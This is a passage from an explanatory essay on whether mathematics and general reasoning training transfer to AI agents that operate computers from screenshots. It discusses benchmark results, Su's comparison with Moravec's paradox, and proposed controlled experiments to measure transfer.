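| Mixture of mathematics and code | 9.5% | 34.3% | 21.2% |

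Training on text-only mathematics helped an agent that works from screenshots. In a task that required posting a question on Reddit, both the mathematics-trained copy and a copy without the extra data first went to the wrong page. The mathematics-trained copy then detected that no submit button was visible and looked for one, while the other kept scrolling up and down.

The paper's headline gain of 5.6 points on WebArena measures progress on tasks, while the gain in completed tasks was 4.7 points. Mathematics data helped more than data about screens on WebArena, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but the two were almost level on AndroidWorld. A separate model did the clicking, so the extra data could only have improved planning.

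The order of training also mattered. The gains above came from mixing screen work into the mathematics stage. When the mathematics came first on its own, the AndroidWorld score stayed at 9.0%. The mixed copies probably also had more practice on the screen examples than the copy with no extra data, but that can't explain all of the gains, because the copy trained to turn screenshots into code got the same mixing and barely improved.

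This is good evidence that some reasoning skill transfers to using screens, at least in a weak model. It doesn't show that screen skill follows automatically from reasoning skill, since every copy of the model still needed screen examples and the best one failed almost four-fifths of the AndroidWorld tasks.

### What the rise of general models can show

Stronger general models have also overtaken some specialist models. On the Minecraft tasks that Liu and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.9%, GPT-6.1 Sol 74.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 82.7%. Game-TARS, the best specialist of a year earlier, had reached 64.5%. This fits the view that general ability comes first, although the general models' developers may have trained them on games too.

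The rise in desktop test scores is even harder to interpret. A new release may combine more training text, more reasoning practice, more computer-use training and a better harness. Sharper screenshots can also raise a score with no change to the model, as they did for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra improved at both reasoning and computer use, but this could be because reasoning helped computer use, computer use helped reasoning, or OpenAI trained both.

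### Su's comparison with Moravec's paradox

In 2025, models that excelled at mathematics still struggled with ordinary websites, which suggests that screen skill does not simply follow from general ability. Su compared this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. For example, a program proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in 1956, but in 1966 a student summer project at MIT to describe the objects in an image turned into years of work.

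Models solved the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while agents scored only about 30 to 60% on benchmarks made up mostly of simple computer tasks. Strength in mathematics was clearly not enough to make models good at using computers. Su gave four reasons for this gap, and the results of 2026 have affected some of them more than others.

Using a computer takes more than clicking and typing. An agent has to work out the rules behind the screen, plan ahead and keep track of what its actions have changed. A long task gives it many chances to make a mistake, and a single one can make the task fail. This argument has weakened for short tasks but much less for long ones, where agents still lose track of which instructions apply.

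**Differing interfaces.** Unlike mathematics, which has fixed rules, websites each work in their own way. An issue in GitHub is a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello, and one shop checks a postcode as the customer types it while another waits until the form is submitted. Su thought it implausible that a single model could capture all this variation. This reason has weakened the most. General models now beat the human baseline on short desktop tasks, probably because an agent that can read an unfamiliar page doesn't need to have memorised it. But the tests mostly use well-known programs, so they are weaker evidence of how models would do on software such as an insurer's 30-year-old claims system.

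An agent may lack context that the person it works for has. Someone ordering groceries, for example, knows which brands the family likes and when a cheaper one will do, but people often can't state such preferences until they see the options. Short benchmarks put the necessary facts in the instruction or the files, so high scores on them are not evidence against Su's argument. On OSWorld 2.0, tasks that required agents to find or ask for missing information were among the hardest.

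**Unwritten know-how.** Su's extreme example is Amazon's cloud service, which has hundreds of tools that professionals typically train for months to use. Agents have made some progress here because they can look up much of that knowledge in manuals, and OS-Wizard showed how much tutorials can help. A company's unofficial approval process is a better example of the knowledge agents still lack, because they can't look it up.

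Developers can have agents practise on varied interfaces and long tasks in copies of software. But agents also lack context and unwritten know-how specific to a person or workplace, and neither better mathematical ability nor more practice using software provides it.

### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would start with several copies of one general model and give each the same amount of further computing power. The copies would differ only in part of their training:

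| Copy | Additional training |
|---|---|
| A | Computer work on the screen |
| B | More ordinary text and images |
| C | Long tasks without a screen, such as repairing programs through a terminal |

Researchers would then test all three on work that involves no screen and resembles none of the training, such as writing proofs, building legal arguments or planning a complicated event. If *S* is a copy's average score on these tests, the transfer from computer work is:

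*T* = *S*(A) − *S*(B)

If *T* is clearly positive, computer work builds general ability. Comparing A with C shows whether the gain comes from the screen in particular. If both improve equally, long practice at taking actions is useful, but the screen adds nothing further. A *T* near zero would mean that computer use is mainly a way to deploy intelligence developed elsewhere.

*T* could also be negative, and developers already take precautions against that. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes mixing 1.9 million general text and image examples into screen training to preserve the model's broader abilities. Liu and colleagues reserved 15% of each training batch for similar material. ByteDance found that heavy game training gave its model stubborn habits. The model might press the space bar to jump even when the instructions named the up arrow, until ByteDance began randomizing the keys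 during training.

The experiment would need several runs of each copy, because small differences can come from chance. Zhang and colleagues report a WebArena completion rate of 10.9% in one table and 8.5% in another for what appears to be the same mathematics training. The experiment would also need models of several sizes, since a small one may be unable to apply what it has learned to other kinds of tasks.

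A second experiment could test whether strong general models need little extra training to learn screen skills. Researchers would take general models of increasing strength, none of them trained on computer work, and measure how many screen examples each needs to reach, say, 75% on OSWorld-Verified. If the number falls steeply as the models get stronger, a developer could reasonably wait for a better model, but if it barely falls, the developer will need the recordings and environments anyway.

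Parts of these experiments already exist in published work. Liu and colleagues compared training on human and scripted Minecraft play, with about 8.7 hours of each and the same number of training steps. The first experiment needs this kind of equal budget. Zhang and colleagues compared many kinds of training data on the same final test, and measured how training on mathematics affects performance on screen work. The reverse experiment, with equal budgets, would measure how training on screen work affects performance in mathematics.
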